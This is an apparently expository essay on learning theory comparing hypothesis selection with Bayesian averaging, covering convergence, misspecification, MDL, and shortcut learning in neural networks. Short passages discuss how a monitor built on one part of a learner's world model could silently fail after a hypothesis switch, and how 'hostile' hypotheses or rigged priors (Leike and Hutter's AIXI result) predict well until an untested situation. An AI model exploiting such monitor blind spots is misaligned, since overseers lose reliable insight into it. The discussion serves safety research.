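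In the other example, the true source is a fair coin with weight 3/7, and the rival has weight 4/7, so selection picks the rival whenever the likelihood ratio is above 3/4. Poland and Hutter design the rival so that its next prediction depends on the current ratio. If the ratio is above 3/4, a 0 takes it to just below 3/4 and a 1 raises it further. If it is below, a 1 takes it to just above 3/4 and a 0 lowers it further. The overshoot at step n is 2^(−n−2), so the ratio converges to 3/4 but keeps crossing it.

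As a result, selection picks the rival after every 1 and the fair coin after every 0, so it switches on about half of all tosses. A long run of 0s can push the ratio so low that it cannot get back above 3/4 in one step. From then on the rival predicts like a fair coin, and selection never returns to it. Poland and Hutter prove that this happens with probability at most 1/4, so with probability at least 3/4 the choice never settles.

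### Conditions under which it settles

As Poland and Hutter report, Andrew Barron found that if all the hypotheses are mutually singular in the limit, selection eventually picks the true one and keeps it, with probability 1. Two distributions are mutually singular if some set of infinite sequences has probability 1 under one of them and 0 under the other. The 0.5 and 0.6 coins are mutually singular because the share of heads tends to 0.5 under one and 0.6 under the other. For repeated independent draws, the result holds because every wrong hypothesis needs, on average, a fixed number of extra bits per observation compared with the true one, so the gap between them grows without limit.

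*The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, a survey by Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), describes a similar property for families of models with different numbers of parameters. If the data come from a model in one of the families, the estimates of both the parameters and their number converge to the right values.

Poland and Hutter use a different argument for hypotheses that are not mutually singular. They first prove that if the truth is on a countable list, and selection between any two hypotheses on the list settles with probability 1, then selection from the whole list does too.

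The proof needs a bound on the probability that a complex hypothesis h ever scores at least as well as the true hypothesis μ. At each string x where h(x)/μ(x) first reaches some number c, μ(x) is at most h(x)/c. None of these strings is a prefix of another, so their probabilities sum to at most 1 under h and therefore to at most 1/c under μ. This means that the ratio ever reaches c with probability at most 1/c. For h to score at least as well as μ, w(h)h(x) must be at least w(μ)μ(x), which requires a ratio of at least w(μ)/w(h). The probability that this ever happens is at most w(h)/w(μ). If the description of h is ten bits longer than that of μ, this bound is 1/1,024.

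Summing these bounds over the tail of the list, much as in Hutter's convergence proof, shows that only finitely many candidates remain, with probability as close to 1 as we like. The selection from a finite list settles down if the comparison between each pair of candidates does.

Poland and Hutter then show that the choice settles down if the hypotheses have two properties. The symbols must be independent, though their probabilities may change over time, and the probability of every symbol at every step must be either zero or at least some fixed δ > 0. For example, a source that alternates fair coin tosses with the binary digits of π has both properties.

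Under these conditions, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses is a sum of independent random terms. If both hypotheses stay competitive with the truth, the sum converges. The selection can then switch between them forever only if the limit is exactly the value at which they tie. If the hypotheses eventually make identical predictions, the ratio stops changing. Otherwise, random terms keep being added, and the limit has a continuous distribution, so it equals the tie value with probability zero.

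Each counterexample breaks one condition. In the table, the probability of a 0 stays positive but falls below any fixed δ. In the coin example, the rival's predictions depend on the history, so each new contribution to the sum can depend on the sum's current value. Poland and Hutter say that independent draws "every so often" would be enough, but they do not know how to remove the independence requirement completely. This limitation matters because language, weather and most other things worth modelling depend heavily on their history.

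Hutter's 2009 paper on total variation gives another reason why history is a problem. Suppose two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the first symbol. If that symbol is a 1, they make the same predictions forever. If it is a 0, they predict the rest as tosses of coins with different biases. Whether data can ever tell the two apart depends on the first symbol, so we can't group the hypotheses on the list in advance by whether data can separate them.

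The same paper sketches a counterexample with independent tosses, in which the true coin has a fixed bias and the rival's bias oscillates around that value while converging to it. The counterexample seems to be wrong if the true bias is strictly between 0 and 1, because Poland and Hutter's theorem covers such pairs and implies that the choice settles. The other examples still establish Hutter's broader point that selection need not settle.

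If the truth is on the list, endless switching also requires the hypotheses that stay competitive with it to tie exactly in the limit. With weights of 3/7 and 4/7 in the table's example, the tie would be at a ratio of 0.75 instead of 0.742, and the last switch would come at step 5. Shifting all the prior weights by small random amounts would give such an exact tie probability zero. Ties are more plausible when description lengths are whole numbers of bits, since the first example needed only a factor of two. Even when the choice is certain to settle, it may take impractically long to do so.

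### One observation near a tie

Even a choice that will eventually settle can be very sensitive to the data before it does. Suppose two hypotheses have posterior weights of 0.501 and 0.499. On an unseen input, the first assigns some event a probability of 0.9 and the second assigns it 0.1. The learner then makes one more observation, to which the first hypothesis assigned a probability of 0.500 and the second 0.505. The observation favours the second by 1%, or 0.014 bits.

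| | Weight of first hypothesis | Prediction by selection | Prediction by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.501 | 0.9 | 0.501 |
| After the observation | 0.499 | 0.1 | 0.499 |

If a ticket pays 1 when the event happens, a learner that selects would pay up to 0.9 for it before the observation and sell it for 0.1 afterwards, losing 0.8 because of 0.014 bits of evidence. A learner that averages would lose 0.002. Averaging does not resolve the uncertainty, and a decision that depends on whether the probability exceeds 0.5 would flip under both methods. But when the averaging learner changes its decision, it estimates almost the same expected loss for both options.

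A near-tie of this kind can last only if the data rarely include inputs on which the hypotheses disagree. A single observation of the outcome for the new input would change the odds by a factor of nine. So the sensitivity is greatest on inputs unlike the training data, which are also the inputs on which a brittle hypothesis fails.

The hundred coin tosses are a milder case. Selection picks the fair coin if there are 56 heads and the 0.6 coin if there are 57. That one extra head moves the selected probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6, while the average moves from 0.544 to 0.555.

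Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the resulting predictors. The main example is subset selection, which fits a linear model with only a few of the available variables and can choose quite different variables when one data point changes. Ridge regression, which keeps all the variables and shrinks their coefficients, is stable.

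In a simple case that Breiman analyses, subset selection leaves a coefficient unchanged if its size is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 1, an estimate of 1.01 stays the same and an estimate of 0.99 becomes 0. Ridge regression divides every coefficient by the same number. If that number is 2, the two estimates become 0.505 and 0.495.

Instability comes from choosing between separate alternatives that score almost equally well, not from keeping only one hypothesis. Ridge regression also keeps only one, but for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the most probable coefficients are also their posterior average, so selection and averaging make the same mean prediction.

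Breiman lists neural networks, including those with weight decay, among the unstable methods. This seems plausible, because a network's training loss can have many separate low points. But Breiman's detailed comparisons cover four kinds of linear regression, and the networks of 1996 were tiny by current standards, so the paper is not strong evidence about large networks.

Instability also makes it harder to judge how good the selected model is. Breiman defines predictive loss as the extra prediction error from not knowing which model in the sequence is best. In earlier simulations, the best subset model often predicted better than the best ridge model, but subset selection still predicted worse overall because its predictive loss was larger. With unstable methods, estimates of the chosen model's error are also much too low. Breiman's remedy is to add random noise to the responses, refit the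 model, repeat this many times and average the resulting predictors.

Breiman's instability concerns how selection responds to a slight change in the data, whereas stabilisation concerns whether selection settles as one sequence gets longer. The three coins are mutually singular, so selection among them settles with probability 1, yet after 100 tosses, changing one toss can still change which coin is selected.

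### Changing the description language

A learner may also select a different hypothesis because the language it uses to describe hypotheses has changed. Barron and colleagues explain that, for any two universal computers, the shortest descriptions of a sequence differ in length by at most a constant c, however long the sequence is. This constant is the number of bits needed to translate between the two machines.

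The choice of hypothesis can still depend on the language. Suppose g and h fit the data equally well. In one language their descriptions take 100 and 103 bits, and in another they take 104 and 101. No length has changed by more than four bits, but selection picks g in the first language and h in the second. If a change of language can alter each length by up to c bits, it can reverse any lead of less than 2c bits. If c is 1,000, it might take about 69,000 tosses for the 0.6 coin to overcome a 2,000-bit lead held by the fair coin.

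Averaging protects much less here than it does against a single observation. In the example, the posterior odds go from 8:1 in favour of g to 8:1 in favour of h. If g gives some event a probability of 0.9 and h gives it 0.1, the averaged probability falls from 0.81 to 0.19.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* gives the example of a string of ten 0s. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. On what the paper calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. After seeing the ten 0s, a learner that selects the shortest program would therefore predict a 0 if it used Python and a 1 if it used the gruesome machine. The name refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every green emerald seen so far fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are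 grue as well as the hypothesis that all emeralds are green.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that how reassuring invariance is depends on whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we choose two machines and then let the sequence grow, the difference in complexity per symbol tends to zero, since a thousand bits over a million symbols is a thousandth of a bit each. But if we choose the sequence first, the difference can be as large as we like. Even for two fixed machines, the predictions of the corresponding versions of Solomonoff's mixture need not converge to each other on every sequence. They do converge with probability 1 if a computable source generates the data, so a defender can reply that the exceptions almost never occur.

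That reply concerns the limit, and real learners stop long before it. Sterkenburg argues that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's mixture for some choice of machine and computing limits, so advice to approximate the mixture gives almost no guidance. Sterkenburg applies this argument to Mingard and colleagues' work on simplicity in neural networks, finding it interesting that a network's prior matches a popular compression method but seeing little use, or even meaning, in treating that prior as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. This seems right. The experiments are evidence about which functions a particular kind of network favours, and we still have to find out whether those functions suit the data.

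### Which changes matter for a world model

Switching between hypotheses forever does little harm to a forecaster that keeps learning. If the true hypothesis is among the candidates, Hutter's theorem on total variation implies that the hypotheses it keeps switching between eventually make almost the same predictions.

Switching to a hypothesis that makes the same predictions in a different way could still cause trouble for someone who relies on the internal details of the world model. The hybrid predictor fails because it combines a number from the old hypothesis with one from the new. An engineer who built a monitor around one part of a learner's world model might have a similar problem, because the monitor could stop working after a switch even if the learner's accuracy stayed the same.

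Switches between hypotheses that disagree about untested inputs are more serious, particularly if learning then stops. In the near-tie, a learner frozen just before the switch would give the event a probability of 0.9 for as long as it was used, while one frozen just after would give it 0.1, even though their records on the data up to then would be almost identical.

A choice that never changes can be just as dangerous. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that averages over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For a learner that only predicts a deterministic computable sequence, changing the universal machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee.

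For any computable policy, one can construct a prior that strongly favours an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. As long as the agent complies, the hypothesis that it is in this environment predicts the same observations as the ordinary mixture, so their relative weights never change. With rewards between 0 and 1, the prior can give this environment 91% of the weight. The agent then expects at most 0.09 from any deviation, so it follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so, however much better the alternatives are.

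The agent's predictions about its own actions can be excellent throughout. Leike and Hutter point out that extra exploration can alleviate the problem. But the agent would have to try actions it expects to be disastrous, and if some of them really are, trying them could cause the damage.

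## What happens when no available hypothesis is true

Most of the guarantees so far assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is the true source of the data. Someone who models language or the weather can't expect that. The best they can usually hope for is the hypothesis closest to the source in relative entropy, which is the one that gives future data the shortest code on average.

Even with only two hypotheses, a Bayesian learner can become nearly certain of one that is wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a learner that puts equal weight on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one that lands heads with probability 0.8, when the real coin is fair. The two hypotheses are equally wrong, and an equal average of them would be exactly right. But every head multiplies the odds in favour of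 the 0.8 coin by four, and every tail divides them by four, so after 55 heads in 100 tosses the odds are 2²⁰, or about a million to one. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a result at least this lopsided, in one direction or the other, more than a third of the time.

### Rivals that get lucky

Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that such mistakes can last forever. They study classifiers, which are rules that assign each input a label of 0 or 1. To apply a two-part code or Bayes' rule, they turn each classifier into a set of probabilistic hypotheses. Under each of these, the label differs from the classifier's output with some fixed probability, whatever the input. If classifier c makes k mistakes on m training examples, the two-part code length is

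log₂(1/w(c)) + log₂(number of ways to place k mistakes among m examples).

Their list contains one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. Suppose the good one has an error rate of 20% and each bad one 35%. A fair coin toss determines each label, and 70% of the examples are hard. On a hard example, each bad classifier is right with probability 1/2, independently of the others. On an easy example, all the bad classifiers are right. The good classifier has the same 20% error rate on both kinds.

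Among m examples, about 0.7m are hard, so a given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2^(−0.7m). Among the first 2^(0.7m) bad classifiers on the list, about one will do so by luck. If prior weights shrink slowly, roughly as 1/k for the k-th classifier, it takes about 0.7m bits to name this one. The labels then take no further bits, because it has made no mistakes. The good classifier takes only a few bits to name, but coding its mistakes takes H(0.2) = 0.722 bits per example, where

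H(μ) = μ log₂(1/μ) + (1−μ) log₂(1/(1−μ)).

With 10,000 examples and one of the priors that Grünwald and Langford suggest, the code takes about 7,213 bits with the good classifier and 7,026 with the lucky one. With a million examples, the code is almost 22,000 bits shorter with the lucky classifier. Any particular lucky classifier soon makes mistakes on new hard examples, but another one further down the list takes its place. The selected classifier therefore keeps changing, and its error rate on new data stays at 35%.

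A bad classifier with error rate μ′ is selected over a good one with error rate μ if 2μ′ < H(μ). The gap is largest at μ = 0.2, where the selected classifier's error rate can be up to 0.1609 higher than the good one's. The list here is fixed, whereas Zhang's earlier example of rivals that fit by chance needed a list that changed with the sample size.

The hypotheses are false because they assume that mistakes are equally likely on every input. But the easy examples are recognisable, because all the bad classifiers agree on them. Grünwald and Langford also describe a variant in which the good classifier is the best of all possible classifiers and only the assumption about its mistakes is wrong.

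For the full posterior, Grünwald and Langford change the construction so that the bad classifiers also make mistakes together. In one version, 40% of the examples are hard, and every classifier, including the good one, is right on half of these. On the easy examples, the good classifier is always right, while the bad ones are all wrong together one time in twelve. The good classifier therefore has an error rate of 20%, and each bad one has an error rate of 25%. A lucky classifier now takes 0.4 bits per example to name and H(0.05) = 0.286 bits to code its remaining mistakes. The total of 0.686 is still below the good classifier's 0.722, so the bad classifiers again take almost all the posterior weight, and averaging does not correct the mistakes they share. The largest gap that Grünwald and Langford prove for averaging is 0.0586, although they suspect that the true gap is as large as for selection.

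Doubling the penalty on description length helps only partly. The condition becomes 4μ′ < H(μ), which no bad classifier meets if the good one's error rate is 20%. But if the good one's error rate is 5%, bad classifiers with error rates up to 7.2% can still win.

A different rule does find the good classifier. It minimises

training error rate + √( (ln(1/w(c)) + ln m) / 2m ).

For a lucky classifier that takes 0.7m bits to describe, the second term is at least 0.49. The good classifier's score approaches 0.20, so it is chosen, even though the prior and the data are the same as before. The failure therefore comes from how the two-part code and the posterior weigh fit against description length.

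Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet this exact problem in practice. The problem also requires a very rich list, because a finite list eventually runs out of lucky classifiers, though this may take a long time. With N bad classifiers of similar weight, lucky ones can keep appearing until the number of examples is on the order of log₂ N. If a network's weights can hold a billion bits, that could be about a billion examples. A strong preference for simple functions, like the one Mingard and colleagues found in small networks, would shorten this period.

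*Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) compares this with the realizable case, in which labels are wrong at random with a fixed probability L. The ordinary two-part code then converges to the best error rate for any fixed source and prior, but no single sample size is enough to get close to that rate for all of them. If the source and prior can change with the sample size, the worst-case error rate tends to 2L(1−L), or 32% when L is 20%. This is still lower than the worst case without the realizability assumption.

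### Fewer bits but more mistakes

The mixture's guarantee on code length still holds. Its code is at most log₂(1/w) bits longer than the code based on any hypothesis of weight w, and the proof doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true. In the example with shared mistakes, the mixture's code is no longer than the two-part code, so it needs at most about 0.686 bits per label, compared with 0.722 for the best single hypothesis. Yet the mixture gets 25% of new labels wrong, while the best classifier gets 20% wrong.

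Solomonoff could infer accuracy from code lengths because he measured excess length relative to the true distribution. The expected excess is never negative at any step, so a small total rules out large errors. When no hypothesis is true and we measure against the best available one instead, the expected excess can be negative, so bits saved on some examples can offset bad predictions on others.

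The mixture's mistakes are still limited, but only weakly. Whenever the label the mixture rates most probable is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2, so coding it takes at least one bit. Grünwald and Langford use this to show that the long-run share of mistakes is at most H(μ), the binary entropy of the best classifier's error rate μ. If μ is 20%, the limit is 72%, which is worse than guessing at random.

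Adding every average of hypotheses to the list, so that the best average is itself a hypothesis, may not fix the problem. Grünwald and Langford show why with three classifiers. On each example, one of them, picked at random, gives the correct label, and the other two both give the result of the same coin toss. Each classifier is wrong a third of the time, and coding the labels with any one of them takes 0.92 bits per label. An equal average of the three takes only 0.79 bits, but it is wrong half the time, because the two that share a coin toss always outvote the third. A learner that converges to the shortest code therefore converges to a worse classifier than any of the three alone.

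### An average that fits the noise

Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar failure in ordinary linear regression. Their learner predicts a numerical outcome from up to 50 variables, averaging over models that use none of them, the first one, the first two and so on. The outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise. But at about half of the data points, all the variables and the outcome are zero. The models wrongly assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, but they do include the correct regression function.

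Until about 100 observations, the learner's squared error was roughly three times that of the best hypothesis. The posterior favoured models with too many variables, and the learner underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but more slowly with 100 variables than with 50, which suggests that it might never recover with an unlimited number. Selecting the most probable number of variables was slightly worse than averaging. When the noise really was constant, standard averaging did very well.

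The points at zero cause the trouble, although they look like the easiest data to learn from. If several models pass through zero and have a small noise variance, they all predict those points very precisely, whatever their coefficients. Their predictions differ elsewhere, so the average of the models is narrow at zero and wide everywhere else. This matches the real noise better than any single model on the list can. The average can therefore have a lower log loss than the best hypothesis, even if every model in it is worse than that hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The average's squared error can still be large, because it depends only on the centre of the prediction, which can be far off.

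### Learning from the data more slowly

Their remedy is to give the data less influence, using a learning rate η between 0 and 1:

posterior weight of h ∝ w(h) · h(x)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. In the example with 55 heads, setting η = 0.1 reduces the odds from 1,000,000:1 to 4:1 and lowers the averaged probability of heads from 0.80 to 0.68, closer to the true 0.5. For a learner that selects a single hypothesis, setting η = 1/2 is the same as doubling the penalty on description length.

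The difficulty is choosing the rate. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, measures how well a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior would predict the next item. It adds up the expected log loss of such draws over the data and picks the rate with the smallest total. Picking the rate that gives the average its shortest prequential code doesn't work, because hypercompression already makes that code short at η = 1. A random draw does about as well as the average if the posterior has settled on hypotheses that predict alike, but much worse if the average does well only because its members disagree.

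In the regression experiments, where half the points carried almost no information, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given error as it did with constant noise, which is about as good as one could expect. With constant noise, it did slightly worse than standard averaging. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble and that it is unclear how often real data cause the same trouble. Lowering the learning rate η to a fixed value does not solve the classification problem. For selection, the condition for a bad classifier to win becomes 2μ′/η < H(μ), and for any fixed η some bad classifiers meet it if the best error rate is small enough.

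Researchers are still working on how to set the learning rate. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) infers it from data. At two extremes of misspecification, the best values were 0 and 1, the ends of the allowed range. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports an exact degeneracy in Gaussian models, which is a reason not to rely on such checks to find the rate. No learning rate can help if the list of hypotheses is bad enough. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) notes that the known consistency results fail if the prior puts all its weight on hypotheses at infinite relative entropy from the source. This happens, for example, if every hypothesis rules out something that sometimes occurs.

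### Picking one of M predictors

Averaging has a clearer advantage when the aim is to predict numbers with a small squared error. Suppose a learner has M fixed predictors and n independent examples, and wants to do almost as well as the best predictor, which may itself be poor. In *Learning by mirror averaging*, Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008) prove that any rule that picks a single predictor has, on some problems, an expected excess error of order √(log M / n). Suitable averages achieve order (log M)/n, which Olivier Catoni had already proved for regression with squared loss.

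The difference comes from near-ties. For two predictions p and q and an outcome y,

((p+q)/2 − y)² = ½(p−y)² + ½(q−y)² − ¼(p−q)².

If two predictors do about equally well but disagree, their average is better than either. A learner also has the most trouble telling which one to pick in these cases. Juditsky and colleagues' proof about selecting a single predictor uses M possible sources, each of which makes a different predictor slightly better than the rest. The advantage is too small for a learner to reliably identify the best predictor from n examples.

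The progressive mixture is the average that achieves the faster rate. Before the first example and after each one, it weights every predictor in proportion to exp(−λ × that predictor's total loss so far) and averages their predictions. The final predictor is the average of all these averages. For outcomes between 0 and 1, λ can be 1/2.

The proof resembles Solomonoff's. With this λ, the function exp(−λ(y−p)²) is concave in the prediction p, so its value at an average prediction is at least the average of its values. Multiplying these inequalities over n+1 successive examples makes the intermediate weights cancel, leaving

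exp(−λ × total loss of the averages) ≥ (1/M) Σ exp(−λ × total loss of g), summing over predictors g.

The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so taking logarithms shows that the averages' total loss exceeds the best predictor's by at most (ln M)/λ. Each average does not depend on the outcome it predicts, so the final predictor's expected excess error is at most (ln M)/(λ(n+1)).

For 1,024 predictors and 10,000 examples, √(ln M / n) is 0.026 and (ln M)/n is 0.0007. Audibert, in *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, gives explicit constants, which lead to these limits on expected excess error for outcomes between 0 and 1:

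| Examples | Progressive mixture, at most | Any rule that picks one, worst case at least | Picking the lowest training error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000014 | 0.00040 | 0.0037 |

The third column also applies to rules that penalize complexity, so no prior could eliminate the gap for selection in every case.

But Audibert's main result limits the advantage of averaging. The fast rate holds for the expected error over training sets, and a learner has only one. Even with two predictors, the progressive mixture has some probability of an excess error of order 1/√n. In Audibert's example, the two predictors always give opposite answers and one is right slightly more often. An unlucky early run can put the better one behind for almost the whole training set, so nearly all the averages favour the worse one. With 1,024 predictors and 10,000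 examples, the excess error that Audibert can guarantee with 99% probability is 0.032, not much better than the limit for selection.

*Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) reduces this risk by running the progressive mixture on K separate samples. The chance that no run gives a good result is at most e^(−K), which is below 1% for K = 5. The learner still has to find or combine the good results, and each run uses less data.

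### Slow to change models

Averaging can also react too slowly when the best model depends on how much data the learner has. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) calls this the catch-up phenomenon. They predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models, one using only the previous character and the other using the previous two. The second model had many more probabilities to learn, so it did worse for about the first 100,000 characters and fell some 40,000 bits behind. After that it predicted better, but its total code length didn't catch up until about character 310,000.

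Posterior weights depend on the whole record, so until then the average behaved almost exactly like the simpler model. Over those 210,000 characters it wasted about 40,000 bits, or 0.19 bits per character. Selecting a model by total code length causes the same delay.

This can happen even when one of the models is correct. *The Momentum Problem in MDL and Bayesian Prediction* (van Erven, 2006) compares a model that fixes a coin's bias at 0.6 with one that has to learn the bias. Suppose the true bias is 0.62 and the second model uses the same prequential estimate as in the hundred-toss example. The second model starts to predict better on average after about 600 tosses, but its expected total code length is not shorter until about 4,700 tosses.

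The remedy is to average over schedules for switching between models. One schedule might use the simpler model for the first 100,000 characters and the other from then on, which avoids the extra bits the other model would need early on. Under a simple prior of the kind that van Erven and colleagues suggest, this schedule takes about 37 bits to describe and saves 40,000. If half the prior weight goes to schedules that never switch, the new code is at most one bit longer than the plain averaging code, whatever the data. The computation is proportional to the number of models times the number of observations. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses the same method to average classifiers in the output layer of a neural network.

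The gain can recur when no finite model is true. A histogram can approximate any smooth density, but the best number of bins keeps growing with the data, so averaging may repeatedly lag behind the best model. Van Erven and colleagues prove that switching keeps the total excess code length to order n^(1/3), the best possible order in this setting. Earlier work and their own simulations suggest that plain averaging is worse by a factor of order (log n)^(2/3), but they have no formal proof of this.

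Switching changes the prior by giving substantial weight to predictors that change their behaviour at a set time, since specifying a switch at step t takes only about 2 log₂ t bits. This matters for hostile hypotheses because, if a list already contains a model that predicts badly in some untested situation, a schedule that switches to it later can predict very well until then.

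## Whether trained networks adopt simple rules that break

If a network behaves like a two-part code, it should start with a rule that has a short description and give it up only once the rule's errors take too many bits to encode. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, using small image classifiers whose training data contained an easy shortcut.

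### When a better rule becomes worth its price

For N training examples, the expected two-part cost of a rule is

bits to describe the rule + N × bits of loss per example.

In an example with invented numbers, a network has to tell water birds from land birds. A rule that uses only the background takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.20 bits of loss per example. A rule that uses the bird takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.05. A third rule, which also uses small clues about where the photographer was standing, takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.01.

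| Examples | Background | Bird | Bird and location clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,050 | 5,010 |
| 6,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 5,060 |
| 20,000 | 4,100 | 2,000 | 5,200 |
| 100,000 | 20,100 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 51,000 | 15,000 |

A rule that looks at the bird takes 900 more bits to describe than one that looks at the background, but it saves 0.15 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total code once there are more than 900/0.15 = 6,000 examples. A rule that uses the location clues gives the shortest code after 100,000 examples. The learner therefore fails on a duck in a field if it has too few examples, and may fail on photographs from a new place if it has too many.

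Averaging over the rules would hardly help. Each example shifts the balance between the first two rules by 0.15 bits on average, so one rule has a thousand times the other's weight about 67 examples before or after the crossover. Doubling the penalty on description length protects selection in other settings, but it would make the problem worse here because the learner would rely on the background until it had seen 12,000 examples.

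To apply this to real networks, Marty and colleagues needed to measure a rule's length in bits. For each feature, they made a training set in which they shuffled all the other features, so that only that feature predicted the label. They then trained networks on growing amounts of these data and used the prequential regret as the rule's length. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

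The task was to judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right label, and its colour indicated the right label in three quarters of the images. Predicting from colour alone leaves a loss of 0.81 bits per image. In the second experiment, shape indicated the right label only 85% of the time and colour by itself did not help predict the label, but a column of pixels held one of 100 patterns that showed how to interpret the colour. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could predict every label.

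Marty and colleagues trained new networks on datasets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled that feature among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. In the first experiment, the networks moved from colour to shape as the data grew. In the second, they relied on shape at intermediate sizes and on the patterns at larger ones, so more data made them more dependent on a cue that could fail elsewhere. When Marty and colleagues varied the noise and the number of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

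This is good evidence that networks make the trade-off, although these networks had only two hidden layers and their transitions were more gradual than the theory predicts. My main reservation is about the word "description", if it suggests something separate from training. The predictions come from the networks' own learning curves, so a rule's description length includes any difficulty the optimiser has in finding it. The experiment shows that the first failure comes from having too little data for a rule of that length. It does not separate the prior's contribution to the length from the optimiser's.

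### Shortcuts that fit perfectly

If a shortcut makes no mistakes in training, more data of the same kind will never favour a longer rule, because the longer rule has no errors to correct. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested such a case by pairing each image of a handwritten 0 with a car and each 1 with a truck. Four standard kinds of network reached 100% accuracy using the digits alone. Replacing the vehicles at random did not change their predictions, although one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

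Calling this a failure assumes that the vehicles are what matters, which the training data doesn't establish. More pairs of the same kind would leave the odds between the two rules unchanged, but pairs whose halves indicate different labels would quickly show which rule is correct.

Later work partly explains and partly qualifies this result. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that if a flat boundary separates the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the single direction that separates them. This is true no matter how many other, more complex features are available, even if using them would make the network much more robust. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and vehicles. It treats the top-ranked spectral components of a trained network as its most important features, and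 finds that networks generally do attend to the vehicles. If so, the networks may have learned more than was apparent from their final predictions in 2020.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when a more complex one predicts better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks classifying textures rely on a few low-frequency cues, meaning broad variations across the image, although the fine detail predicts better. The networks can learn the fine detail, and they do when the training images lack a simpler cue. Given enough data, a two-part code would switch to the better cues. One possible reason the networks don't is that the gradient for a simple feature keeps pushing in the same direction, while the gradient for a complex one fluctuates. That would be a failure of optimisation, but a shortage of data could produce the same pattern.

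Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that some shortcuts have to break. They study transformers that evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10. One version writes every step into a single sequence and can read all of it. A recursive model instead starts a new context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer.

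Suppose the right answer to a subproblem depends only on that subproblem, and the learner has found a rule that reads the whole sequence, fits the training data, and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the subproblem. This rule must get at least one training subproblem wrong when given that subproblem alone. Otherwise it would itself be a fitting rule that needs only the subproblem, and would have to be shorter than itself, which is impossible.

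Yang, Li and colleagues planted six shortcuts in their experiments. In one, the final answer always matched a value returned by a deeply nested step, so the network could copy that value. On new problems where the shortcut still worked, the full-sequence version was right at least 99.7% of the time in all six cases. Its accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7% on problems where the shortcut failed, and 70% to 99% of its answers there followed the shortcut. The recursive version's accuracy stayed between 86% and 99.7%.

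Both versions end with one setting of the weights, so keeping a single hypothesis can't explain the difference between them. The restricted view acts like a prior that assigns zero probability to rules using outside information. But Yang, Li and colleagues did not measure the description lengths of the rules their networks learned. The networks may have learned the shortcuts because they were shorter, or because gradient descent found them first.

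They also tested longer problems without a planted shortcut. The full-sequence version's accuracy fell from 99.6% just below the training limit of 595 tokens to 24.5% at 1.25 to 1.5 times that limit. The recursive version was still 99.3% accurate at those longer lengths. It is harder to tell here what the network learned instead of the intended rule, because a longer sequence is unfamiliar in several ways at once.

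None of these experiments is evidence of hostile hypotheses. The planted shortcuts predict well and then fail suddenly, but they fail because the experimenters changed the data, and a shortcut that copies a number serves no goal.

### A map of Manhattan

A learned world model can also be accurate in one use and unreliable in another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each ride as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns.

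Almost all the predicted turns were legal, but legality is a weaker test than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. Someone who chose columns at random without looking at the board would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore added a test of compression. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. A perfect model has a compression score of 1. They also forced the taxi to take detours.

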